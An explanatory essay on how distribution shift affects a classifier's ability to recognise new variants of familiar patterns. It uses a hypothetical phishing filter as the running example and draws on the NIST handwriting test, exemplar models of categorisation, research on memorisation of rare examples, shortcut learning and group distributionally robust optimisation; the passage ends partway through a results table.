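# How distribution shift affects the recognition of new variants of familiar patterns

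## New variants, new kinds and the ways data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced a system's training examples and the process that produces its inputs in use. The term comes from machine learning, where developers usually build and test systems as if there were no such difference. A developer collects examples, sets some aside at random, trains the system on the rest and uses its accuracy on the held-out examples to predict its accuracy in use. This prediction is reliable as long as later inputs come from the same source, but often they don't. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, or a swindler may rewrite his letter, so that the system receives a familiar pattern in a new form. Whether it recognises the pattern then depends on the examples it was trained on, the features it learned from them and how its inputs have changed.

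The running example is a hypothetical filter for phishing mail. Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or a courier to get a password or a payment. The filter learned from several years of mail that people had sorted into phishing and honest. Much of the phishing was the parcel scam, in which a supposed courier claims to be holding a parcel and asks for a small fee through a link. A pattern is what the members of a class have in common, or the rule they follow. In the parcel scam, the pattern is the false courier, the small fee and the link to a fake payment page.

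Now four messages arrive. One is the parcel scam in new wording, and another is the same scam as a text message, with a picture of a QR code instead of a link. Both are variants because they follow a rule the filter has already learned but differ from the stored examples in other ways. The QR code message is probably harder to recognize because it shares fewer surface features with those examples.

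The third message asks the reader to give a calendar app access to their mailbox. It involves no fee, fake page or password, and nobody had tried the scheme when the developers collected their mail. This is a new kind, an input that belongs to none of the classes or rules the system learned. Its label, phishing, is familiar, but the filter learned that label through particular schemes, and none of them leads from this message to the correct answer. If the filter gets it right, it does so by luck or through a very general cue, such as a tone of urgency. The line between a variant and a new kind therefore depends on how finely one draws the classes, and drawing that line automatically is a separate problem.

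The fourth message is genuine. The courier has begun collecting customs fees through a link sent by message. The text matches the old scam almost word for word, but the correct answer is now "legitimate" instead of "scam".

The experiments in *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on a phishing filter of the same name, give some idea of how much new wording alone reduces detection. The filters were trained on scams written by people and then tested on scams written by a language model. The honest mail came from one source throughout, and the alarm threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A rule that stored only phishing mails and compared new messages with them word by word caught only 27.2% of the machine-written scams and 44.0% of unfamiliar human-written ones. CyberCane, which compares messages by embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), caught 87.7% and 87.6% respectively.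 The paper attributes this to the embeddings. But a simple classifier that also worked on words, and had learned from honest mail as well as phishing, caught 91.7% of the machine-written scams, so the lack of honest examples may have hurt the first rule as much as its reliance on words.

### Two distributions and four types of shift

Each message x has a correct answer y. The training distribution P assigns a probability to every pair (x, y) that could have appeared among the training examples, and the deployment distribution Q does the same for the messages the filter receives in use. An input is in-distribution if P produces inputs like it with some regularity, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if such inputs are absent from P or very rare in it. An OOD input can still belong to a familiar kind. For example, the QR-code message may be absent from P and still be a parcel scam.

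Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the expected error of a predictor f under Q as its error under P plus a price for the change:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f)

Ordinary learning theory is about the first term. Zhao gives three reasons why the second can be large even when the first is tiny. The new inputs may lie where the training data had no coverage, like the QR code. The answers may follow a different rule, as with the courier's real fees. Or the system may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the answer in the training data but doesn't make the answer correct. Bad spelling is a plausible shortcut for a phishing filter, and it fails when fraudsters write without spelling mistakes.

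The names for the types of shift come from splitting the joint probability into factors, either P(x)·P(y|x) or P(y)·P(x|y), and asking which factor moved.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, when fraudsters reword the parcel scam, the mix of messages changes, but whether any given message is fraudulent does not.

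In label shift, the classes change in frequency but not in content, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, phishing might rise from 1% of the mail to 10%, with the same scams in the same proportions. This is harmless for clear cases, but it can change the best verdict on a doubtful message. If a phrase is 99 times as common in phishing as in honest mail, a message containing it is equally likely to be phishing or honest when phishing makes up 1% of the mail. At 10%, the odds are 11 to 1 that it is phishing. A pure label shift therefore cannot also be a pure covariate shift, unless each message determines its class with certainty.

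Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, written as P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The courier's new fees are a proper example, because a text that used to be a fraud is now a genuine bill. The doubtful phrase also fits the formula, but only the odds changed in that case. Whether the courier example is concept shift depends on what the filter receives as input. If x is the text alone, the genuine bill is an old input with a new answer. If x includes the web address behind the link, the bill is a new input and the change is a covariate shift, which a filter that has learned to check addresses may handle quite well.

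Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups within the data. For a group g, P(g) ≠ Q(g), while P(x, y|g) = Q(x, y|g). In December, for example, parcel scams become more common and tax scams less common, but the scams of each type don't change.

Usage of these terms varies. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) uses "concept drift" to describe how phishing detectors slowly become obsolete as fraudsters change their methods, though much of that is covariate shift as defined above.

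### Why real shifts mix the types

Suppose a gang moves the parcel scam to text messages in December. The scam's wording changes, phishing becomes a larger share of the traffic, and parcel scams become a larger share of phishing. The courier rewrites its own notices because customers now distrust its messages. The gang's decision has caused every type of shift except concept shift, which may follow if the new notices resemble last year's scam.

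Research on spam filtering also describes several kinds of change occurring together. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) uses spam as its example of a change in P(x|y), because spammers disguise the content and presentation of their mail. It also notes that several types of change often occur together and are hard to know in advance, and that what counts as spam depends partly on how users interpret it. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objects to treating the problem as classifying a fixed set of texts. A working filter faces changing class proportions, a changing target concept, and spammers who adapt to the filter.

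In one test in *CyberCane*, filters exceeded their 1% limit on false alarms because the legitimate mail had changed. When the legitimate mail came from a single source and only the scams changed, no method went above 1.2% false alarms, which is evidence that the new scams did not cause the excess.

According to Zhao, the most common mistake is naming a type of shift without checking whether the supposedly stable part is stable. Each type implies that something has stayed the same. Correcting a filter for label shift, for example, assumes that this month's phishing looks like last year's, and a sample of recent phishing can show whether it does. Checking matters because the correction for one type of shift can do harm under another. If the courier's notices have become genuine, raising the assumed share of phishing makes the filter block more of them.

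### Accuracy, variant by variant

For the question of recognition there is a more convenient way to write down what a shift does. Divide the inputs into variants v so that each input belongs to exactly one. Let Q(v) be the share of variant v in deployment and a(v) the system's accuracy on it. Then

accuracy under Q = Σ_v Q(v)·a(v)

This is the rule for averaging over groups of unequal size. Replacing Q(v) with P(v) gives the accuracy on a test set drawn from the training distribution.

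Suppose the filter correctly classifies 98% of messages from old variants and 60% of those from recent ones. When old variants make up 90% of the mail, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942, or 94.2%. If the mix shifts to half old and half recent, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79, or 79%. Overall accuracy drops by 15.2 percentage points even though the filter's accuracy on each group is unchanged. The filter was already weak on recent variants, but this had little effect on overall accuracy while they were a small share of the mail.

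Now suppose a new variant arrives, the filter is right on it only 20% of the time, and the mix becomes 40% old, 40% recent and 20% new. Accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.672, a further loss of 11.8 points. The earlier loss came from a variant already in the training distribution, so breaking the original test score down by variant would have revealed the 60% accuracy. The new variant had P(v) = 0 in that distribution, so the original test score had no term for it and no breakdown could have revealed the 20%.

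The formula can also be used to calculate how much a repair would help, because raising a(v) by some amount adds Q(v) times that amount to the total. Raising accuracy on the recent variants from 60% to 90% adds 3 points in the original mix and 15 points after the move to half and half. A developer who ranks repairs by their effect on the old test will underrate this one.

The analysis so far assumes that a(v) stays fixed while the mix of variants changes. Concept shift breaks that assumption. A filter that flags 98% of messages with a certain text is right on only 2% of them once that text is used for a genuine bill. Changes within a variant also break it, for example if "parcel scam by mail" covers both crude and polished versions and the polished ones become more common. Defining variants more finely fixes this second problem but leaves fewer examples for estimating each a(v).

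### The NIST handwriting test

A well-documented early case is a 1992 test by the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of how well machines could read single hand-printed characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports results for more than 45 systems from 26 organisations. NIST had offered the organisations a training set written by 2,100 of the Census Bureau's permanent field workers. The test set came from 500 high-school students, who filled in forms during class.

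LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates below 1% on characters held out from the training set but did much worse on the test. Only about half of the systems got below 5% error on the test digits, which students had written. No training could have removed some of that error, since a person who sorted the first 10,000 test digits by eye got 1.57% of them wrong.

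To find out how much of the problem came from the data, NIST ran the same classifier with all four combinations of training and test writers, and never tested it on anyone whose writing was in the training data.

| Digits used for training | Error on Census workers | Error on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on Census digits did 5.1 points worse on the students' digits, whereas one trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the students' digits were more varied and largely covered the variation in the Census digits. When the table's figures are put into the formula, with the two groups of writers as the variants, the Census digits are the better training set if students produce less than about 37% of the writing, and the students' digits are better above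 that.

The crossed seven, a variant with a bar through its stem, was far more common among the students than among the Census workers. Kodak entered two versions of its system that were identical except that one had crossed sevens added to its training data. The addition cut the error on digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. If nothing else changed, the share of crossed sevens in the test multiplied by the gain in accuracy on them was about 0.6 percentage points.

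Differences between the Census workers and the teenagers may not explain the whole gap. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Census workers were better motivated, but they also write that the role of the writers "has not been proven". NIST had used different programs to cut the two sets of forms into single characters. The older program, used on the Census forms, yielded 9% fewer digits, mainly because it failed on characters that touched or overlapped, so it may have thrown out the difficult ones. That would still be a distribution shift, since P and Q include every step that produces an input, but the software would be part of the cause. The results for capital letters also differed from those for digits. A classifier trained on either set of capitals had about 19% error on the other, so neither set was more general.

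LeCun and colleagues removed the gap by putting digits from half of the student writers into a new training set and digits from the other half into a new test set, then filling up both with Census digits. They did this because a recogniser does best on the kind of data it was tuned for, and because their methods for matching a model's complexity to its data required both sets to follow the same distribution. The result was MNIST, and *Cold Case* (2019) reports that hundreds of publications have since achieved ever better scores on it. This kind of fix requires examples from both sources. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, start from the same case and turn to language models, which learn from past text and then have to work on text that nobody had yet written.

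## How similarity to stored examples decides recognition

A filter could recognise a reworded parcel scam without a rule for parcel scams. It would only need to store the messages it learned from, measure how similar a new message is to each of them, and classify the new message by the most similar ones. Psychologists developed this idea into a theory of how people categorise things, precise enough to calculate whether people will recognise a given variant as a member of its class. They call a stored example used for comparison an exemplar.

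In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Medin and Schaffer proposed that people judge categories from stored exemplars alone. Most theories of the time assumed that people also use knowledge about the category as a whole. In context theory, a new item acts as a retrieval cue that brings back what a person knows about similar items. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to items that differ by degrees, for instance in size or brightness, and called it the generalised context model. In an example from the handbook chapter *The generalized context model* (2012), people represent the category of birds by storing individual birds in memory, and they classify a new animal by its similarity to them.

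### From distance to verdict

The model first converts the distance d between the new item and an exemplar into a similarity s:

s = exp(−c·d)

An exemplar at distance 0 has a similarity of 1, and each further unit of distance divides the similarity by the same factor. The constant c, called the sensitivity, sets the size of that factor. The model then adds up the similarities class by class. The probability of a class A is the summed similarity to its exemplars divided by the summed similarity to all exemplars:

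P(A | x) = Σ_{e in A} s(x, e) / Σ_{all e} s(x, e)

Suppose the filter has stored two phishing messages and one honest one, and c = 1. A new message lies at distances 1 and 2 from the phishing messages and 1.5 from the honest one. The similarities are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.223, so the probability of phishing is 0.503 / 0.726 = 0.69. A variant of the scam then arrives, at distances 3 and 4 from the phishing messages and again 1.5 from the honest one. The phishing similarities shrink to 0.050 and 0.018, the probability drops to 0.23, and the filter lets the message through. If the developer now stores one labelled example of the variant, and the next such message lies at distance 0.5 from it, the new exemplar adds 0.607 to the phishing sum and raises the probability to 0.75.

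The sensitivity, c, determines how far an exemplar's influence extends. With c = 2, the variant's phishing score is only 0.05 before the filter has stored an example of it and 0.88 afterwards. Storing ten more copies of the old scam at distance 3 instead would raise the score from 0.05 to only 0.36. With c close to 0, every exemplar counts about equally regardless of distance, so the score is close to the share of phishing among the stored messages, here two in three.

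Because the formula is a ratio, adding the same amount to every distance does not change the result. A message at distances 11 and 12 from the phishing exemplars and 11.5 from the honest one also gets 0.69 with c = 1, although it resembles nothing the filter has stored. Its sum of similarities is about 22,000 times smaller than the first message's, which shows that it is unfamiliar, but a filter that reports only the ratio omits this information. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses the sum of similarities to model how people decide whether they have seen an item before and how typical they find it.

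### Attention changes the distances

The distance is itself a weighted sum of the differences on each dimension m:

d(x, e) = Σ_m w_m·|x_m − e_m|

The weights w_m add up to 1 and represent the attention given to each dimension. For dimensions that people perceive as a unit, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, the model usually uses straight-line distance instead. Suppose the filter records a message's wording and the action it requests. The variant differs from one stored scam by 6 in wording and 0 in request, from the other by 7 and 1, and from the honest message by 1 and 2. Equal weights of 0.5 give the same distances as before, 3, 4 and 1.5, and a 0.23 probability of classifying the variant as a scam. If wording gets a weight of 0.1 and the request 0.9, the distances become 0.6, 1.6 and 1.9, and the probability rises to 0.83. The stored examples are the same in both cases,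 but the second set of weights reduces the effect of the variant's unusual wording.

If a researcher can choose the attention weights after seeing the results, the model may fit almost any pattern of answers. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, limited that freedom by measuring the distances between stimuli in a separate task. Participants learned to identify 16 stimuli one by one, and he mapped the stimuli so that those people often confused lay close together. He then used the same map to predict performance in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention shifts from task to task, so the weights could still vary, although the positions of the stimuli were fixed.

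### Exemplars or prototypes

On the rival account, people store a summary of each class, called a prototype, which is the class's central or average member. They assign a new item to the class whose prototype it resembles most.

In classic experiments published in 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele took a few patterns of nine dots as prototypes and made distortions of each by shifting the dots at random. Participants learned to sort the distortions by the prototype they came from, without seeing the prototypes themselves. When tested, they sorted the prototypes nearly as well as the distortions they had practised on, and better than new distortions. In a follow-up two years later, a week's delay hurt performance more on the practised distortions than on the prototypes. People seemed to have formed an average of the examples and remembered it better than the examples themselves.

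Exemplar theorists can explain the same results without assuming that people store an average. The prototype is close to many exemplars at once, whereas a training item may be highly similar only to itself, as Nosofsky and Johansen point out. Suppose four training items each lie at distance 1 from their centre and 2 from one another. With c = 1, the centre has a summed similarity of 4 × 0.368 = 1.47 and each training item has 1 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.41, so the centre scores slightly higher even though nobody stored it. With c = 2, the training items lead by 1.05 to 0.54. If a week's delay makes people's memories less distinct, which corresponds to a fall in c, the training items lose their lead, much as in the follow-up.

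An experimenter can tell the accounts apart by using categories for which they predict different mistakes. Medin and Schaffer built such categories from items with four two-valued features. With the values written as 1 and 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototypes are 1111 and 0000. Item 1110 shares three features with the prototype of A and item 1010 shares two, so the prototype account predicts that 1110 should be at least as easy as 1010. But 1110 differs in only one feature from two B items, 1100 and 0110, while 1010 differs from its nearest B items in two. If distance is the number of differing features and c = 1, the generalised context model predicts a 0.69 chance of the right answer for 1110 and a 0.80 chance for 1010. Participants did make fewer errors on 1010.

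Critics, notably David Smith and John Paul Minda, replied that nine items with four features each are easy to memorise and have little family resemblance, so the design favours exemplar memory. They found that a prototype model fitted the early stages of learning better when categories were larger and better structured. The evidence for exemplars is therefore strongest where people practise a small set of items for a long time. It also comes from a narrow range of material. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, describes the field as focused on adults sorting abstract visual forms, where prior knowledge is unlikely to help much.

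For a machine, the choice between the two accounts matters in practice. Suppose a filter has learned from a thousand parcel scams and its developer adds one example of a distant variant. If the filter compares messages with the average scam, the new example moves that average only about a thousandth of the way towards the variant, and the filter still misses the next message like it. An exemplar filter may catch the next one immediately, but one wrongly labelled message can cause errors just as quickly.

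### What variety among the examples does

Posner and Keele also varied how much the training patterns differed from one another. People who trained on stronger distortions took longer to learn the categories, but later they sorted new and even more distorted patterns better than people who had trained on mild ones. On the exemplar account, this is because varied examples spread over more of the space, so an unusual new item is more likely to have one nearby. This would also explain why, in the NIST test, a classifier trained on the students' varied digits did much better on the Census workers' digits than one trained on the Census workers' digits did on the students'.

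For an item that lies between two classes, however, variety within a class can make the exemplar model less likely to choose it. Suppose a new message is at distances 2, 2.1 and 2.2 from three nearly identical bank notices, and at 2, 4 and 6 from three very different phishing messages. With c = 1, the summed similarities are 0.369 for the notices and 0.156 for phishing, so the model gives phishing a probability of 0.30. Someone who considered the spread of each class would choose phishing instead. The notices hardly vary, so a message 2 units away is probably not one of them, while phishing messages often lie that far apart.

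People don't consistently follow either account. When experimenters make the difference in variability conspicuous, participants tend to put the in-between item in the more varied class, as they would if they were considering the spread. But changing the relative variability of the two classes has also shifted their answers in ways that neither account predicts. A filter that sums similarities can misclassify in-between messages whenever honest mail is uniform and fraud is varied, unless c can differ between classes or regions of the space.

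### Why rare variants call for memorisation

If a single stored example can decide whether a model recognizes a variant, it matters how many variants have only one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, addresses this question by modeling each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common, but most are rare and form what statisticians call the long tail. A training set drawn from such a mixture will contain many singletons, which are examples with no others from the same subpopulation.

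Feldman defines memorisation by what happens when an example is missing:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i after training with it] − Pr[correct on example i after training without it]

A value near 1 means that the system gets the example right only because it trained on it. Feldman argues that such memorisation can be useful, although textbooks generally treat it as a fault because fitting oddities and mislabelled examples seems to do nothing for new inputs. A singleton may be an outlier that will never recur, in which case memorising it gains nothing. But it may also come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, and then the system will meet more members of that subpopulation in use. The system can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it has to memorise the outliers as well to get the useful singletons.

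Suppose a filter learns from 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are singletons. Suppose also that 100 of the singletons come from scams that each make up one message in 10,000, and that the filter would misclassify these scams without the examples. Memorising all 1,000 singletons then adds 100 × 1/10,000, or one percentage point, to the filter's accuracy, and the other 900 contribute nothing.

Feldman proves a general version. An algorithm's expected error is at least

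(lowest achievable error) + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation of frequency α turns up exactly once in n draws with a probability proportional to α(1−α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that turned up once. It is the share of future inputs that a learner can expect to lose for each singleton it refuses to fit.

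For a numerical case Feldman takes 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The loss is then at least 0.47/n for each unfitted singleton, about five times what it would be if every singleton came from the very rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that fits none of them therefore does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible one, whose error is about 15% with ten balanced classes. (Multiplying 0.47 by 17% gives 8 points. The difference is presumably because a guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.)

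Feldman's argument assumes that a system's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its predictions on the others, so that fitting one example helps it recognise related ones. Methods that classify by the nearest stored example plausibly have this property, and he shows that linear classifiers have it when the subpopulations are distinct enough. He argues only that deep neural networks are likely to have it. The argument also depends on the labels being mostly right. If an example has many neighbours with a different label, the neighbours are better evidence of how to label similar cases, and memorising the exception can reduce accuracy.

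Feldman's theorem assumes that training and deployment distributions are the same. When the distribution shifts, a memorised example can matter more. If a scam that made up one message in 10,000 grows to 5% of the mail, the one memorised example may add up to 5 percentage points of accuracy instead of a hundredth of a point, as long as the new messages resemble it.

### Testing the argument

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the system many times without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with only thousands. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, then compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. The difference in accuracy on that image estimates how much the networks memorise it, and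 the difference on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 each for the MNIST digits and for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The larger drop fits Feldman's theory, although the difference is modest.

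In a more specific test, the researchers looked for training images that networks memorise and that noticeably help on a particular test image of the same class. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image. When the researchers removed the helpful training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Since the 888 images make up 8.88% of the test set, the drop in accuracy on them accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Nearly all the benefit of these memorised images therefore went to the few test images that resembled them.

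Some of that benefit has little to do with recognising variants. The strongest influences, above 0.4, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs in the same series, which were present because of how people assembled the datasets. Training sets gathered from the web have the same problem on a larger scale. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these were between images that looked very much alike but did not come from the same series. So true variants do benefit, but by less than 2.5 points.

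*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the test to language. It estimated memorisation with influence functions, which approximate, without retraining, the effect of removing an example. It again found that removing the most memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

Further evidence comes from differential privacy, a training method that restricts memorisation by limiting how much any single training record can change the finished model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Reduced memorisation may not explain all of that loss, because private training usually adds noise, which can hurt accuracy in other ways. But *Datamodels* (2022) reviews this work and notes that the loss differs across subgroups and that pruning, which removes parts of a trained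 network, has a similar effect. Feldman's theory predicts the largest losses for the rarest groups.

Memorisation is not always beneficial. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, observes that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how memorisation can do harm. A network that has learned a feature that works for most of the training data can memorise the exceptions, and once its training error is near zero, training no longer pushes it to learn a better feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

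*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) provides the most direct test under distribution shift. The networks took three images as input and had to predict the sum of their labels. Most images were MNIST digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each with its own label from 0 to 9. Each of these characters appeared exactly once in training. The test inputs contained two of them together, which never happened in training. Some networks were trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes it harder to fit single examples. Others were trained without this restriction and memorised the data.

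| How the network combines the three images | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each alone, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each alone, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each alone, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped the networks that processed each image separately but made almost no difference to the one that mixed the images. The test input contained two characters the network had already seen, but the combination was not close to anything in training. The architecture therefore determined whether the network could use what it had memorised about each character. The experiment is small, and its test characters were the same images used in training, so it shows recognition of new combinations but not of new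 drawings. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with another feature.

### The space in which distance is measured

All these results depend heavily on which images count as near each other, as another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments shows. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its learned representation, and trained only a new final layer on random subsets of the images. This left 38 training images with a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 in their main experiment, which trained complete networks. The representation had already moved the unusual images close to others of their class, so the final layer could classify them without having seen their labels. Whether an image is an exception or an ordinary member of its class therefore depends on the representation as well as the image.

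In experiments, a psychologist can work out the similarity space from which items people confuse. Nobody can do that for a scam that doesn't exist yet, so a filter has to use the space it learned in training. If that space records only the text, the courier's genuine bill is very close to the old scams, and storing those scams more accurately makes the filter block the bill with more confidence. The QR-code scam has the opposite problem. It is far from every stored parcel scam in a space based on words and links, but close to them in a space based on what the sender wants the reader to do.

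## How the features a model learned decide which variants it recognises

A filter compares messages in a space defined by features, the properties of an input that the model computes and weighs. Training gives a feature weight because it helps predict the label in the training data, whether or not it relates to what makes a message fraudulent. Two features that work equally well under the training distribution P can therefore lead to opposite predictions on the next variant.

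A phishing filter might use two cues, bad spelling and the requested action. Bad spelling agrees with the correct label in 95% of the training mail. The requested action, a small payment through an unfamiliar link, is part of what makes the message a scam, but the filter reads it imperfectly, so this cue agrees with the label in only 85%. If half the mail is phishing and the two cues err independently, using both is no more accurate than using spelling alone. When they disagree, the odds are 0.95 × 0.15 to 0.05 × 0.85, or about 3.4 to 1, that spelling is right, so the best rule under P follows spelling every time.

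Then fraudsters start to write with language models, and spelling matches the label only half the time. The spelling filter's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance, while the request filter still scores 85%. A developer who had compared the two on held-out training mail would have wrongly chosen the spelling filter.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built an image test on this pattern, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives its exact settings. A model has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that classifies every shape correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. They also colour the digits so that colour matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. A model that uses only colour therefore scores 85% on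 the pooled training data and 10% on the test.

### Textures and backgrounds

The best-known early evidence comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2018 made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Texture predicts the class well in ordinary photographs, but a line drawing of a cat has the shape without the fur. Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that texture helps in classifying animals, whereas shape is more robust for artificial objects.

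In a second classic test, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so this group barely affects average accuracy on test images with the same mix. On such images, a standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy, but it reached 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

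Sagawa and colleagues found the same gap in two other tasks. In classifying hair colour in celebrity portraits (CelebA), where blond men are rare, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. The shortcut in MultiNLI is a word such as "never", which crowd workers often used when writing contradictions. Models also learn shortcuts in grid puzzles.

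### Why training uses a shortcut when the true cue is perfect

In the spelling example, the true cue was the weaker one, which is enough to explain its neglect. But a bird's shape should determine what kind of bird it is, and the network still relied on the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for the cause in tasks made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the true cue determines the label and the true cue's distribution never changes. The shortcut takes only two values and is independent of the true cue within each class. Even so, linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, can end up using the shortcut. The researchers trace this to two kinds of imbalance in the data, geometric and statistical.

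The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and predicts the label from the sign of the total. If gradient descent runs long enough on linearly separable data, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only the true cue has to fit every example with it, so it needs larger weights than one that uses the shortcut for the majority, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the true cue only as much as the minority requires.

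Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by the true cue alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. With a shortcut of value +1 or −1, its weight w_s in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If the shortcut agreed with a message's label, reversing it lowers the message's score by 2·w_s. A message that scored exactly 1 is then misclassified if w_s is above 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. As the correlation weakens and the minority grows, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w_s towards 0.

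The statistical skew arises because training stops before it reaches the max-margin classifier. In the simplest case, both cues take the values +1 and −1, the true cue always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it 95% of the time. At the start, every example has about equal influence, so the first step moves the true cue's weight by 1 unit and the shortcut's by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps shrink as the loss falls, so the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the true cue's declines slowly, roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time. The ratio at t = 1,000 therefore does not halve until about t = 1,000,000.

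To isolate the effect of statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made a balanced dataset in which each image appeared twice, once with the shortcut matching its label and once with the shortcut reversed. They then duplicated the matching half until it outnumbered the other half ten to one. The copies added no new points, so the geometry of the data was unchanged, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

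The theorems cover only linear classifiers on these easy tasks, where classifiers don't rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. On harder tasks, classifiers can fail in other ways. In one experiment with cat and dog photographs, most training images were tinted bluish and a few greenish, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Making all the test images greenish still lowered the network's accuracy by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels that nobody would notice by eye.

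### Training for the worst group

One remedy changes what training tries to minimise. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training examples into groups g and minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g E_{(x,y) from P_g} [loss(θ; x, y)]

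where θ stands for the model's parameters and P_g for the distribution of group g.

In the phishing example, the groups could be the messages where spelling agrees with the label and those where it doesn't. The spelling filter classifies all of the first group correctly and none of the second, while the request filter classifies 85% of each group correctly. The spelling filter has the higher average accuracy, at 95% to 85%, but the request filter is more accurate on the worst group, at 85% to 0%.

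This often fails with large networks, because they can fit every training example. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the network has met both objectives, but its test accuracy on the worst group may still be poor. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example, or a strong penalty on large weights.

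| Training | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
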